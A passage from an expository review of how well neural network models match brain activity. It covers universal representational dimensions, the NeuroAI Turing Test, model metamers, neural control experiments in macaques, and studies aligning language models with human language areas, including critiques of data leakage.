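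Networks with more universal dimensions also predicted macaque IT better, with a correlation of 0.74. But universality was unrelated to ImageNet accuracy and to the number of weights. This fits poorly with the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, according to which more capable networks should have more in common.

Human labels can't fully explain why the universal dimensions resemble the categories that people name. Chen and Bonner found universal dimensions across networks trained on different tasks, some of which needed no labels, such as solving jigsaw puzzles made from photographs. Mahner and colleagues found that networks trained on photographs alone were no less universal than ones trained to match photographs with captions. The choice of photographs did seem to matter, since a network trained only on faces had about half the universality of similar networks trained on varied objects.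 People mostly photograph things that interest them, so the photographs could introduce a human influence even without labels.

Universality also depends on which networks one compares. Chen and Bonner point out that if every network in a set had learned to count red pixels, that useless feature would get a high universality score. Both studies used networks built for purposes people care about. Chen and Bonner also discarded information about where in the image each feature appeared, so their result doesn't cover how networks and brains represent position.

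### How both findings can be true

A made-up network shows how a shared core can exist alongside a great deal that the brain lacks. Suppose the brain represents images along ten dimensions, each with a variance of 20. The network has the same ten, plus 800 of its own with a variance of 0.25 each. The shared dimensions have a total variance of 200, and so do the network's own. If every unit draws half its variance from each set, and there is no noise, the measures give these results:

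| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Forward predictivity | 100% |
| CKA | 0.99 |
| Reverse predictivity, averaged over units | 50% |
| Share of the network's dimensions that the brain predicts | 1% |

The CKA score is nearly perfect because it depends on the squares of the variances, so each shared dimension counts 6,400 times as much as one found only in the network. According to Mineault, the two lines of work seem to conflict because measures that give most weight to strong dimensions are barely affected by the many weak ones, whereas reverse prediction tests each unit separately and detects the weak dimensions' combined effect.

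Two studies suggest that some of a network's larger features are peculiar to it, so real networks don't divide neatly into a strong shared core and a weak private remainder. Chen and Bonner found that even some of a network's ten strongest components were largely its own. Mahner and colleagues removed their 50 dimensions one at a time and found that the model-specific ones mattered as much to a network's similarity table as the universal ones did. These dimensions aren't principal components, so the two results aren't directly comparable.

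Different people's brains also share many weak dimensions of activity. Gauthaman, Ménard and Bonner (2024), in *Universal scale-free representations in human visual cortex*, compared fMRI responses to natural scenes across people. They found only about ten shared dimensions when they matched responses by anatomical location, but hundreds when they first rotated one person's activity to fit another's and then tested the fit on new images. They detected still more within single individuals, and the number appeared to be limited only by the amount of data. A standard RSA was sensitive to only a handful of these dimensions.

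Ten dimensions may be enough to preserve a network's RSA score, but two people share far more than ten. This result casts doubt on Mineault's interpretation of the reverse scores, that networks represent more dimensions than brains do. If the brain has thousands of dimensions, the network's extra ones may just be different from the brain's. Testing this would require comparing the weak dimensions of networks with the weak dimensions that people share.

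### The NeuroAI Turing Test

Feather, Khosla and colleagues (2025) propose in *Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test* that a network should resemble a brain as closely as another brain does, in behaviour as well as representation. The researcher chooses a measure of similarity, calculates it between every pair of animals and between the network and each animal, and compares the two sets of scores. The network passes if a statistical test detects no difference between the sets and the network's scores aren't systematically worse.

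Existing networks score much better by this standard. Suppose a network explains 50% of the variance in one monkey's IT neurons and a second monkey's neurons explain 55%. The network is then only halfway to the noise ceiling, but it explains 91% as much variance as the second monkey's neurons do. Feather and colleagues put the real figure at about 90% for standard IT recordings, with similar results for human fMRI responses to natural images. They conclude that these tests leave little room for improvement and that researchers need harder ones. Networks still fall far short elsewhere in the brain, including a region of the monkey's frontal cortex and human auditory areas.

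Agreement between animals can be low for reasons such as noisy recordings or too few neurons, and then almost any network can reach that level. Feather and colleagues accept this but attribute the problem to the datasets. They recommend measuring how agreement between animals grows as researchers add neurons, images and repeats. In the mouse visual cortex, extrapolation suggests that agreement approaches a perfect score as more neurons are recorded.

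Small numbers of animals cause a further problem. With two monkeys, regression gives two scores between monkeys, one in each direction, and two between the network and a monkey. Even if both of the network's scores are lower, a rank-based test gives p = 0.33, because chance would separate the two pairs completely one time in three. No network could fail that part of the test, so the verdict would depend only on whether the researcher considers the difference systematic.

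Feather and colleagues treat each measure as a test of a different kind of similarity. A network can nearly pass with forward regression and clearly fail with reverse regression, because regression works equally well in both directions between two monkeys but not between a network and a monkey.

### Comparing patterns across brain areas

Höfling and colleagues applied the NeuroAI Turing Test to moving images by comparing 47 vision networks with fMRI recordings from ten people who watched more than 1,000 three-second videos. The recordings covered early visual areas and both the ventral and dorsal streams. With linear regression, the best networks matched human brain activity at least as well as different people's activity matched each other in almost every area. With representational similarity analysis (RSA), the networks did not reach that level.

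The top networks were trained very differently. V-JEPA 2, which had the highest scores overall, learned by predicting hidden parts of videos. CLIP learned from captions, and VGGT learned to work out the three-dimensional structure of a scene. Scores for individual brain areas couldn't distinguish these networks, so Höfling and colleagues looked at how each network's score varied from area to area. They call this alignment pattern analysis, where "alignment" means similarity to the brain.

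The idea is that a good model of V1 should match V1 well, V2 slightly less well and the higher areas badly, because one person's V1 relates to another person's visual areas in that way. The analysis lists a layer's scores for all the areas and correlates the list with the corresponding list from human brains. Here is an invented example with four areas, where FFC is an area high in the ventral stream:

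| | V1 | V2 | V4 | FFC | Correlation with the brain's pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another person's V1 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.2 | – |
| Network A | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.99 |
| Network B | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1.0 | −0.70 |

Both networks score 0.9 for V1, but only network A relates to the other areas as V1 does.

The brain patterns were very consistent between people and distinct for each area. For six areas, including V1, V2 and V3, they also resembled the anatomical wiring between regions, which Höfling and colleagues took from scans of 1,065 other people. No network matched the brain patterns as closely as people matched one another. V-JEPA 2 matched them poorly for most areas despite its high scores. Requiring both a good score and a good pattern left far fewer candidates for most areas.

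A poor pattern may mean only that one layer mixes features that the brain keeps in separate areas, in which case regression can pick out the ones that predict each area. The pattern therefore doesn't show which computation a network gets wrong. Höfling and colleagues divided each score by the average score between pairs of people, and they question whether the differences between networks mean much when so much of the variance remains unexplained. Comparing each person with the average of the other nine gives a substantially higher standard, which they think may be a better target.

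Moderate similarity between brains and networks may come mostly from general-purpose features. Natural scenes have strong statistical regularities, and brains and networks could both adapt to these but use them differently to recognise an object or follow a movement. If so, much of the similarity comes from a shared visual world, and we can learn little from similarity scores about whether a shared task has led brains and networks to the same computations.

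## Tests with specially made images and brain stimulation

Photographs are a weak test of rival models because the features in them tend to occur together. A monkey's face has a rounded outline and a furry texture, while a brick has neither. Suppose a neuron responds to the rounded outline. A model that predicts its activity from outlines and a model that predicts it from fur would both get a perfect score on photographs of monkey faces and bricks. A smooth plastic mask or a fur rug would show which model is right, but a collection of photographs may contain few such objects.

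Experimenters can make images that separate features that usually appear together. They use a model to design an image that should change a neuron's activity in a particular way, then show it to an animal and measure the neuron's response. A model that relied on fur only because fur usually accompanies faces will fail when an image shows one without the other.

### Driving neurons past their usual range

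In 2019 Pouya Bashivan, Kohitij Kar and James DiCarlo used a network to design images for chosen sites in macaque V4. They first fitted a regression from the network's units to each site, as in an ordinary prediction test. Backpropagation can then calculate how a small change to each pixel would affect the predicted response, so a program can keep adjusting the pixels to raise it. In one test, they tried to push a site beyond its strongest response to natural images, and often succeeded. In another, they tried to excite one site while keeping the responses of the others low, and partly succeeded. ENN's *Putting vision models to the test* reports the conclusion that such models may be similar enough to the brain to control brain states in animals.

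This is better evidence than a prediction score, because the model had to be right about images unlike any used to fit it. But an image that excites a neuron may also contain a lot that doesn't affect the neuron's response. The result also doesn't show whether another network would have done better.

### Images that only a network recognises

*MAME* defines metamers as physically different inputs that a system processes as equivalent. Colour screens rely on human metamers, such as a mixture of red and green light that can look the same as pure yellow light. In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) made metamers for networks and tested whether people could recognise them.

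They recorded the activity that a photograph evoked at one stage of a network. Then they adjusted the pixels of a random-noise image, without changing the network's weights, until the image evoked almost the same activity at that stage. Every later stage then matched too, so the network gave the altered image the same label as the photograph. If the network ignores only differences that don't matter to human recognition, people should also give both images the same label.

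People sorted the images into 16 categories. They did worse when the researchers had matched a later stage of the network, and for the last stages they were close to guessing. Many of the images from those last stages looked like noise. Four of the first five networks tested ranked 1st, 2nd, 4th and 11th on a neural prediction benchmark at the time, so a high prediction score did not prevent this failure. Networks trained to recognise spoken words failed in the same way, as did vision networks trained without labels.

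Adversarial training made the metamers easier to recognise, while training with random alterations of the same size didn't. People still had trouble with metamers from the late stages. Among adversarially trained networks, those that best resisted misleading alterations didn't reliably have more recognisable metamers (the correlation was 0.31 and not statistically significant), so the benefit of the training doesn't seem to come from robustness itself.

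Other networks also tended to misclassify the metamers that people couldn't recognise. Each network is therefore insensitive to some differences that affect both people and other networks. If training led every network to the same solution, a second network should have classified the first one's metamers correctly.

A network that worked as human vision does would not label as a bird an image that looks to people like static, even if it had learned only from photographs. However, these networks never had to deal with noise in training, so their errors on it may reveal little about how they process photographs.

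### Images on which models disagree

Another approach is to look for images that particular models classify differently. Tal Golan, Prashant Raju and Nikolaus Kriegeskorte introduced these "controversial stimuli" in 2020. A program searches for an image that, for example, one model classifies as a 3 and another as a 7. The researchers then ask people what they see. At least one of the models must be wrong about people's answers, and nobody has to decide in advance what the image actually shows.

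Kriegeskorte explains the reasoning in the Zuckerman Institute's *Why are Scientists Looking to Provoke Disagreement Among AI Models* (2026), an interview about his August review with Golan and Schütt. People and most models classify ordinary digits almost perfectly, even when the models are based on quite different theories. One theory is that vision recognises a 7 by its features, such as a sharp angle and a diagonal line. Another is that vision uses knowledge of how each digit produces an image to find the digit that best explains the image. In the 2020 study, a model of the second kind best predicted people's judgements of handwritten digits, although no model fully explained them. The method only ranks the models tested, so the best of them may still be a poor model of the brain.

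The approach also works with sounds and brain recordings. Skrill, Feather and Norman-Haignere (2026), in *Neural prediction decorrelation reveals that adversarial robustness substantially improves DNN prediction accuracy*, synthesised sounds for which a standard network and an adversarially trained one gave unrelated predictions of brain activity, then played them to people in an fMRI scanner. The adversarially trained network predicted the responses substantially better in every region of auditory cortex they tested. This difference had not shown up with natural sounds.

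### Eleven steps along a neuron's scale

Driving a neuron as hard as possible tests only the top of its response range. Parametric control is a more demanding test because the experimenter sets a series of target responses, from weak to strong, and checks whether the neuron produces each one.

Prince, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Parametric control along the encoding axes of IT neurons uncovers hidden differences*, tried this with two versions of ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network, one with ordinary training and one with adversarial training. They recorded from parts of IT that respond to faces in two macaques, and used 800 photographs to fit a regression predicting each site's responses from each network. At many sites, the two networks predicted responses to new photographs almost equally well.

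They then picked the five most reliable sites in each monkey and ten starting photographs. For every site and photograph, each network guided the production of 11 altered versions, with predicted responses rising in steps from below the original's to above it. The monkeys saw these images the next day. These are the average correlations between the intended and actual responses:

| Network that guided the images | First monkey | Second monkey |
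|---|---|---|
| Adversarially trained ResNet-50 | 0.855 | 0.711 |
| Standard ResNet-50 | 0.470 | 0.308 |

Squaring these figures shows that, in the first monkey, the intended level accounted for roughly 73% of the variation in firing with one network and 22% with the other. The two networks have the same design, so the difference must come from their training.

Differences between the two networks' images may explain what went wrong. *Feature accentuation along the encoding axes of IT neurons uncovers hidden differences* (2025), from the same group, reports that the adversarially trained network strengthened coherent outlines, including face-like curves, while the standard one mostly altered textures such as fur. Prince and colleagues also made "controversial" images, for which one network predicted strong firing and the other weak firing. Only the adversarially trained network's predictions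 correlated positively with the neurons' actual firing.

The first result came from only ten sites in two monkeys, all in face-responsive regions. The group has since tested ten networks, including convolutional networks and transformers, with recordings from V3, V4 and the front part of IT in five macaques (Wang, 2025, *SfN 2025 Nanosymposium*). All except AlexNet, an early convolutional network, predicted responses to photographs about equally well. Adversarially trained networks of both designs consistently changed the neurons' responses as intended, with correlations above 0.8 at some sites. This makes it less likely that the first result was specific to ResNet-50 or to face neurons.

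*Parametric Neural Control Differentiates Top Neural Network Models of Primate Visual Cortex* (Kempner Institute, October 2026) presented the group's comparison of leading networks, again with 11 target firing rates, some far outside a neuron's natural range. Wang, Prince and colleagues (2026) list three findings from this larger evaluation in *A Regression Theory of Dissociation between Brain Prediction and Control*. Networks that predicted neurons' responses well couldn't always control them. The networks that failed tended to add fine, rapidly varying detail to their images, and this detail had less effect on the neurons. Some networks that couldn't produce effective images could still predict which images from other networks would work.

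The effects of adversarial training are less consistent in studies of ordinary images. *Increasing neural network robustness improves match to macaque V1 eigenspectrum* reports that it improved predictions of V1 neurons, and *How well do models of visual cortex generalize* found that robustness was the only measure that predicted how accurately a network modeled neural responses to naturalistic images. But *Small-scale adversarial perturbations expose key differences between ANN-based vision encoding models* found that adversarial training made predictions of brain data less accurate. The benefit of adversarial training is much clearer when researchers use the networks to make new stimuli.

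### Why a good predictor can be a poor controller

Wang and colleagues trace the gap between prediction and control to the regression. Take a neuron that responds only to an image's coarse structure, and a fitted model that has wrongly given some weight to fine detail:

neuron = coarse

model = coarse + 2 × fine

Suppose that across photographs, coarse structure has a variance of 1, fine detail has a variance of 0.01, and the two are uncorrelated. The model's error is 2 × fine detail, with a variance of 4 × 0.01 = 0.04, so the model explains 96% of the neuron's variance on photographs despite this mistake.

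An experimenter can now use the model to alter an image. The most efficient way to raise the model's prediction is to change each feature in proportion to its weight, for example by adding 1 unit of coarse structure and 2 units of fine detail. This raises the prediction by 1 + 2 × 2 = 5, but it raises the neuron's response by only 1. The added detail is 20 times that feature's standard deviation in photographs, so the image looks quite unnatural.

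In this example, the neuron still follows the intended steps, but more weakly. Without noise, the correlation would be perfect, but noise makes the weak response harder to detect. If the noise has a standard deviation 0.3 times that of the intended responses, a correct model gets a correlation of 0.96 and the faulty one gets 0.55.

Regression produces this kind of mistake because photographs contain little information about features that barely vary. In ordinary regression with uncorrelated features, reducing a feature's variance a hundredfold makes the typical error in its weight ten times larger. The example also explains the networks that can judge images but not make them. If a better model adds 1 unit of coarse structure without changing the fine detail, the faulty model correctly predicts a rise of 1.

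If this explanation is right, control may fail even when a network contains the features that a neuron responds to, because the regression combines them badly. *Small-scale adversarial perturbations expose key differences* offers some support, since regressions that used fewer of a network's features gave more stable predictions without losing accuracy. But the choice of network also matters, since Prince and colleagues found large differences between two networks fitted to the same recordings. The weak features that mislead the regression may overlap with the network dimensions that brain activity can't predict.

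### Small changes to ordinary scenes

McNeal and Ratan Murty (2025), in *Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes*, tested how very small image changes affect models of the human brain. They fitted 14 standard networks, along with adversarially trained ones, to fMRI responses from areas that respond mainly to faces, bodies or places. The networks' accuracy was nearly identical. But for the standard networks, pixel changes too small for people to notice caused large shifts in the predicted responses. Shuffled noise of the same size had little effect.

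Changes designed for one standard network also had little effect on the others. If all these models had found the features that the brain uses, the same small change should have affected them all. Changes designed for adversarially trained networks carried over better, especially when the researchers allowed larger changes. These changes also made sense to a human viewer. Raising the predicted response of the face area made an image look more face-like.

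McNeal and Ratan Murty treat the standard networks' sensitivity to tiny image changes as a departure from the brain, but they made no new brain recordings, and their conclusion may be premature. In *Noninvasive precision modulation of high-level neural population activity via natural vision perturbations* (Gaziv, Goulding and colleagues, 2025), researchers made nearly imperceptible changes to photographs, and neurons in monkey IT responded strongly. Sensitivity to tiny changes is therefore not enough to make a network unlike a brain, and it also matters which changes the network is sensitive to.

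Gaziv and colleagues recorded from about ten IT sites at a time in three macaques. They fitted an adversarially trained ResNet-50 to the sites' responses to more than 10,000 photographs, then used the model overnight to alter new photographs, aiming to change the activity of some sites without affecting the others. One site had responded to the original photographs with 54 to 294 spikes per second, and the altered versions raised its average to 514. A less responsive site reached an average of 152, within its natural range of 27 to 164. Lowering activity generally worked less well than raising it.

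When the researchers targeted a combination of sites, activity moved in the intended direction by an average of 2.7 standard deviations of the natural responses, about 2.6 times the size of the unintended changes. As a demonstration, they reproduced a recognisable MIT logo, column by column, as a pattern of IT activity.

The network overestimated how large and how precise the effects would be. To find out why, Gaziv and colleagues replaced the monkey's neurons with units from the network itself, so that the model had exactly the right features. Even when they fitted the model with as many images as ImageNet provides, the ratio of intended to unintended change was five times lower than predicted. A large part of the shortfall in real monkeys could therefore come from fitting the model to the neurons, as the regression theory suggests, though differences between the network and the cortex may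 also contribute.

This degree of control would be hard to get from a model that had only learned which features go together in photographs. The successful networks have captured something causal about how changes in an image affect IT neurons. But this finding only concerns inputs and responses, which can match even when the mechanisms differ, as they did in Ann's and Clara's sums.

Standard and adversarially trained networks scored equally on photographs, but the features they relied on affected real neurons very differently. Equal scores are therefore poor evidence that networks have converged on one another or on the brain. Adversarial training makes the task more demanding, and the resulting networks can be used to control neurons better, which fits the contravariance principle. But nobody has shown that brains become robust in the same way, and McNeal and Ratan Murty do not claim that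 they do.

### Stimulating the cortex directly

An altered image reaches IT through the eyes and the earlier visual areas, so if the animal then behaves differently, the cause may lie outside the recorded neurons. In *Representation with a capital 'R'*, Prince, Alvarez and Konkle distinguish activity that merely encodes information from representation in a stronger sense, which they propose to test by causal perturbation. One way to do this in an animal is microstimulation, in which an electrode passes a small current into the cortex.

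Mehrer, Lonnqvist and colleagues (2025), in *Model-guided microstimulation steers primate visual behavior*, used networks to choose where to stimulate IT in two macaques. Current spreads to nearby neurons, so the networks needed a spatial layout. The researchers arranged each layer's units on a flat sheet and trained neighbouring units to respond alike. They then placed a virtual grid of electrodes on the sheet, at the position where its responses to images best matched those from the monkey's implant. They simulated the current's effect on a unit at distance d from the electrode as

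change in activity = min(30 + γf, 200) × e^(−d/λ)

in spikes per second. Here f is the frequency of the electrical pulses, γ converts it into extra firing, and λ is a distance that grows with the strength of the current. The effect is strongest at the electrode, where it can't exceed 200, and fades with distance.

For each site, the researchers generated series of seven images that changed gradually from one appearance to another. The monkeys saw an image and chose which end of the series it more closely resembled. On some trials, the researchers also applied current at the site. The network had predicted which combinations of electrode and images would shift these choices most. A second experiment allowed more candidate sites, but only one monkey took part because the signal from the other's implant had deteriorated.

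| | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Monkeys | 2 | 1 |
| Correlation between predicted and actual shifts | 0.58 and 0.53 | 0.09 (not significant) |
| Overall shift in the intended direction | Not significant | Significant (p = 0.043) |

In the first experiment, the network predicted which combinations would have larger effects, but the monkeys' choices didn't shift reliably overall. In the second, the choices shifted, but the network couldn't predict where the effect would be larger.

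Mehrer and colleagues call the work a proof of principle and acknowledge these gaps. They also had no time to test randomly chosen electrodes and images, so the shift in the second experiment might have appeared without the network's guidance.

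## Language models and the human language areas

The experiments in which researchers steer an animal's neurons have no close equivalent for language, because monkeys can't follow a story. Researchers compare language models with recordings of human brain activity. Many focus on the language network, which AlKhamissi (2025) describes as a set of frontal and temporal regions in the left hemisphere that respond robustly and selectively to language. Tuckute and colleagues have used language models to choose sentences that raise or lower activity in this network, but most studies only predict its responses to ordinary text.

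### Next-word prediction as a shared principle

In 2021 Martin Schrimpf and colleagues compared 43 models with three sets of brain recordings. Feghhi, Hadidi and colleagues reanalysed the same data and described it in *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?* (2024). In the first set, people in an fMRI scanner read short passages one sentence at a time. In the second, five people read isolated sentences while electrodes on the surface of the brain recorded its activity. In the third, five people listened to stories in a scanner.

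Schrimpf and colleagues used the regression method from studies of vision, with text instead of images. GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights, scored highest. On one dataset, it accounted for all of the variance that was not due to noise. Models that were better at predicting the next word also tended to be better at predicting brain activity, so Schrimpf and colleagues suggested that the language network may be optimized to predict upcoming words. If so, brains and models would resemble each other because they perform the same task.

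Two studies in 2022 seemed to support this. Goldstein and colleagues recorded from electrodes in people listening to a podcast, and reported signs that the brain predicts a word before hearing it. Caucheteux and King used fMRI recordings from 100 people and MEG recordings from 95, who read isolated sentences. They too found that models that were better at predicting words were also better at predicting brain activity, though they claimed only that brains and algorithms "partially converge".

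The correlation could arise even if the brain doesn't predict words. To predict the next word, a model has to keep track of the topic, the grammar and the meaning of the earlier words, and a listener would need to track these things even without predicting what comes next. Antonello and Huth proposed this kind of explanation in 2024, after finding the same correlation in their own data.

### How neighbouring sentences leak

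Feghhi and colleagues raised a more basic problem, which is that some of the high scores came from the way researchers had divided the data. An fMRI signal changes slowly, so scans taken close together tend to be alike whatever the person is reading. Suppose a volunteer reads four sentences about bees and later four about volcanoes, and one voxel responds like this:

| Passage | Sentence 1 | Sentence 2 | Sentence 3 | Sentence 4 |
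|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bees | 5.0 | 5.4 | 5.2 | 4.8 |
| Volcanoes | 2.0 | 2.2 | 1.8 | 2.4 |

The voxel may have been more active during the first passage only because the volunteer was more alert or the scanner's signal drifted. If the experimenter hides the third bee sentence and predicts its value from the average of the other three, the prediction is 5.07 and the true value is 5.2. Doing this for all eight sentences in turn explains 96% of the variance, even though the method uses only the responses and which sentences came from the same passage. If the experimenter instead hides the whole volcano passage, the method can average only the bee sentences. It then predicts 5.1 for every volcano sentence, which is about 3 too high.

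Schrimpf and colleagues assigned sentences to the training and test data at random, so a test sentence usually had neighbours in the training data. A language model receives the earlier sentences of a passage along with the current one, which makes its activity similar for neighbouring sentences. It can therefore benefit from the random assignment without representing anything that the brain represents.

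To find out how much this mattered, Feghhi and colleagues built a predictor with no linguistic content. It gave sentences from the same passage overlapping patterns of numbers, and sentences from different passages unrelated ones. On randomly divided data, it predicted brain responses better than GPT-2 XL in both passage-reading experiments. It accounted for about 82% of the variance that GPT-2 XL explained in one experiment and 63% in the other.

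Feghhi and colleagues then put each passage entirely in either the training data or the test data. This nearly reversed the ranking of GPT-2 XL's layers. The middle layers now did best, whereas the earliest and latest layers had done best when the data were divided randomly. Layer scores under the two splits correlated at −0.93 in one experiment and −0.76 in the other, so any conclusion about which stage of the model resembles the brain would have depended on how the researcher split the data.

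Keeping passages whole prevents the leakage but leaves other confounds. For example, the fMRI signal rises at the start of a story when people listen to one. GPT-2 has a built-in code for each word's position in the text, so it could predict this rise without representing what any word means.

A sentence's length and its position in the passage also explain why models with random, untrained weights predict brain activity fairly well. Feghhi and colleagues found that untrained GPT-2 XL added nothing to what they could predict from these two features alone. The network encodes length by accident because its units' outputs are slightly positive on average, so summing them over all the words gives a larger total for a longer sentence. Some researchers had instead taken the untrained models' success as a hint that the transformer design is itself brain-like.

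Training did add something. Most of trained GPT-2 XL's score came from length, position and static word vectors, which represent each word with the same list of numbers wherever it appears. Information about sentence structure and which sense of a word was meant added a little.

### What the critique does and doesn't reach

The group then tested more models and methods. In a 2025 preprint, *Illusions of Alignment Between Large Language Models and Brains*, they concluded that the theoretically interesting connections in the three datasets were "driven largely by fragile methodologies and overlooked confounds." In 2026, *Nature Communications* published a more mildly worded version, *Spurious alignment between large language models and brains*, in which the group wrote that some of the apparent similarity had arisen this way and that many studies avoid the pitfalls.

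Between the two versions, the neuroscientist Samuel Nastase posted a detailed review of the preprint in *Open reviews* (2025), calling the group "unequivocally correct" about the methodological errors. When whole passages are held out, two of the main results from 2021 disappear in those datasets. Models like GPT, which use only the preceding words, no longer predict brain activity better than models like BERT, which use the words on both sides, and how well a model predicts words no longer correlates with how well it predicts brain activity.

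Nastase worried that readers would extend the criticism to studies that hadn't made the error. Caucheteux and King kept neighbouring moments together when dividing their data, as did Goldstein and colleagues. The correlation with word prediction also appears in Caucheteux and King's much larger sample, and Antonello and Huth found it in people who had each listened to five hours of stories. The 2021 datasets, by contrast, came from ten people or fewer, and two used simple, rather artificial text. Nastase has co-authored several of the studies defended in the review and admits that personal familiarity biased the selection. But researchers report how they divided their data, so that part of the defence is easy to check.

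The critique therefore undermines both the argument from untrained models and the claim that a model can explain everything explainable in the language network, but the similarity between models and the brain could still be real.

### A story in three languages

Yang, He and colleagues (2026) designed the study in *Cross-lingual brain-language model alignment is robust but challenges hierarchical and computational accounts* to avoid the leak. They used fMRI recordings from 49 English, 35 Mandarin and 28 French speakers who had listened to *The Little Prince* in their own language, in nine runs of about ten minutes each. They fitted the regression to eight runs and predicted the ninth, then repeated this until every run had served as the test.

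The main model was a multilingual version of BERT. Its activity predicted responses across much of the brain in all three languages, and the regions it predicted overlapped considerably between languages. But the correlations were small, with the highest average over large networks of brain regions being 0.038, or about 0.14% of the variance. These figures are not corrected for noise and come from people who heard the story only once, so they understate how much of the real brain response the model captures.

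Other results make it hard to say which computations, if any, the model and the brain share. Static word vectors, which ignore context, predicted brain activity as well as BERT or slightly better overall. Within BERT, however, context did help. The last layer added to the context-free input layer's predictions for 46 of 416 regions, while the input layer added nothing to the last layer's predictions for any region.

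Yang and colleagues also found no match between the order of the model's layers and the order of processing in the cortex, where early layers would predict sensory areas and later ones would predict areas that combine meanings. GPT-2 and the larger model Mistral didn't show a simple progression either. Brain scores also didn't follow how well each layer could predict words. They suggest that the brain scores mostly reflect information about word meanings that persists from layer to layer.

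Their choices may explain some of this. They gave BERT only the current sentence, 15 words on average, which limits how much context could help. They also acknowledge that the story is simple. Nakagi, Chiba and Kishino (2026) allowed much more context in *What Shapes Brain Alignment of Large Language Models during Dialogue?* They used recordings from seven Japanese speakers holding conversations in a scanner, and held out whole sessions for testing. Three larger models predicted brain activity both when people spoke and when they listened, and the scores rose as the models received more of the preceding dialogue.

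The two studies also disagree about intrinsic dimension, which is roughly the number of independent values needed to describe a layer's activity. Nakagi and colleagues found that layers with a higher intrinsic dimension predicted the brain better, but Yang and colleagues found no match between intrinsic dimension and brain prediction.

Timing is another possible reason for the missing hierarchy. HealthDay's *Study Finds Human Language Processing Mirrors How AI Understands Words* (2026) reports research in which later brain responses to a spoken story matched deeper layers of language models. Yang and colleagues note that studies using electrodes or MEG have found similar effects, and that fMRI may be too slow to detect them.

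Even a clear match between layers and brain responses would be harder to interpret than in vision. Neuroscientists already knew the order of areas in the ventral stream when they began comparing it with networks, so they could check the match against that order. *Large Language Models as Modal Models in Linguistics* (2026) points out that nobody understands the stages of language processing well enough for a similar check, so there is no agreed way to tell a shared mechanism from a superficial correlation.

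### Whether better models are more brain-like

*Brain-Language Model Alignment* reviews 25 fMRI studies from 2023 to 2025 to test the prediction that better models are more like the brain. Twenty-two of the studies used regression and so share that method's weaknesses.

Several studies found that larger models predict brain activity better, with scores rising roughly in proportion to the logarithm of model size. *Do Large Language Models Think Like the Brain?* (2025), a typical example, reports that models which did better on a test of sentence understanding also correlated more strongly with brain activity, and that the middle layers gave the best predictions.

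But larger models have wider layers, which give a regression more features for predicting brain activity. When Lin and colleagues compared trained models with untrained ones of the same size and counted only the gains from training, the advantage of larger models shrank or even reversed. Evidence on instruction tuning, the further training that teaches a model to follow requests, is similarly mixed. One group found that it raised similarity to the brain by 6% on average, and another found no significant benefit after controlling for model size.

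The reviewers conclude that the evidence supports the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, though they acknowledge that neither size nor word prediction fully accounts for the similarity. Their conclusion seems too strong, given what Lin and colleagues found when they controlled for size. One of the reviewed studies found that a model trained on 100 million words, about as many as a child might hear, was nearly as similar to the brain as models trained on billions. Later improvements in word prediction didn't make it more similar.

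AlKhamissi's group, with researchers at EPFL, MIT and Georgia Tech, examined this levelling off by following models through training. *Language models resemble more than just language cortex* reports their finding that the correlation between models and the language network changes considerably during training. Similarity rose as the models learned the rules of language, then levelled off while they continued to gain world knowledge and reasoning ability. Parra (2025), summarising the result in *Neural Correlates of Language Models Are Specific to Human Language*, writes that similarity stops growing at around human-level linguistic competence.

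This plateau is easier to reconcile with convergence than the one in vision. People do much of their reasoning outside the language network, so there is no particular reason to expect that learning to reason will make a model more like that network. The processing behind the model's new abilities might resemble activity elsewhere in the brain or nothing in the brain at all, and a comparison limited to the language network can't show which.

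The models also learn things that aren't part of human language. *Dissociating language and thought in large language models* (2023) gives the example of predicting where a line of text will break, and argues that the models do correspond to the brain's language network, but not one-to-one.

### Training a model to lose its similarity

None of these studies shows whether the features that predict brain activity contribute to the model's performance or are incidental. Merlin and Toneva (2026) tested this in *When Language Models Lose Their Mind* by removing the model's similarity to the brain and checking what else the model lost.

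Merlin and Toneva used small versions of BERT, GPT-2 and Llama, and fMRI recordings of people reading either a chapter of *Harry Potter* or stories from a radio programme. They added a layer to each model and trained it to predict the recordings from the model's activity. Backpropagation would normally adjust the model to improve these predictions, but they reversed the sign of that adjustment, so the model changed in ways that made the recordings harder to predict. At the same time, ordinary training on the text preserved the model's ability to predict words. A control model went through the same procedure with the scans in scrambled order, so there was no real brain information to remove.

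They compared the two on more than 200 datasets that test knowledge of language, such as whether a verb agrees with its subject or which part of speech a word is. The model that had lost its brain similarity did worse overall. The losses seemed largest for grammar and meaning, but no single area of language showed a significant difference when the results were averaged over all the models and recordings. For GPT-2, the difference just missed significance with *Harry Potter* (p = 0.055), and with the radio stories the procedure removed too little similarity to give consistent results.

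Merlin and Toneva conclude that similarity to the brain is necessary for linguistic competence, but the data also fit a narrower claim, that competence requires information about grammar and meaning. Activity in the language areas depends on the grammar and meaning of what a person reads, so erasing whatever in a model predicts this activity will erase information about grammar and meaning. The model would then do worse on the tests even if it used that information quite differently from a brain. The tests were also indirect, because a small added classifier extracted each answer from the model's activity. They show what information is accessible in that activity, but the model may not use all of it.

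The two models predicted words equally well on the comparison text. This counts against the idea that next-word prediction forces a model to become brain-like, at least for small models after a short period of extra training.

Merlin and Toneva also trained models to become more like the brain, and these brain-tuned models beat the control models in every setting. That comparison is less convincing, because the control models had gone through the sign-reversed training and the brain-tuned ones hadn't. The brain-tuned models did better than the original models in most settings.

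*The Score Is Not the Structure* (2026) describes a stricter design, in which a benefit counts as evidence for the brain signal only if the brain-trained model beats two separate controls. Training on 627 sentences raised the model's CKA score with fMRI data from 0.095 to 0.337, but the score was measured on those same sentences, so it doesn't show that the similarity would extend to new ones.

### Who did what to whom

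In ordinary text, sentences with different meanings usually contain different words, so a model can match the brain quite well by tracking words alone. Fodor, Murawski and Suzuki (2025) separated meaning from word choice in *When word order matters*, which eLife published in revised form in May 2026. They wrote 108 sentences in six groups, with similar words within each group. One group began with "the cameraman brought the equipment to the director". Swapping the cameraman and the director changes who brought the equipment to whom but keeps every word.

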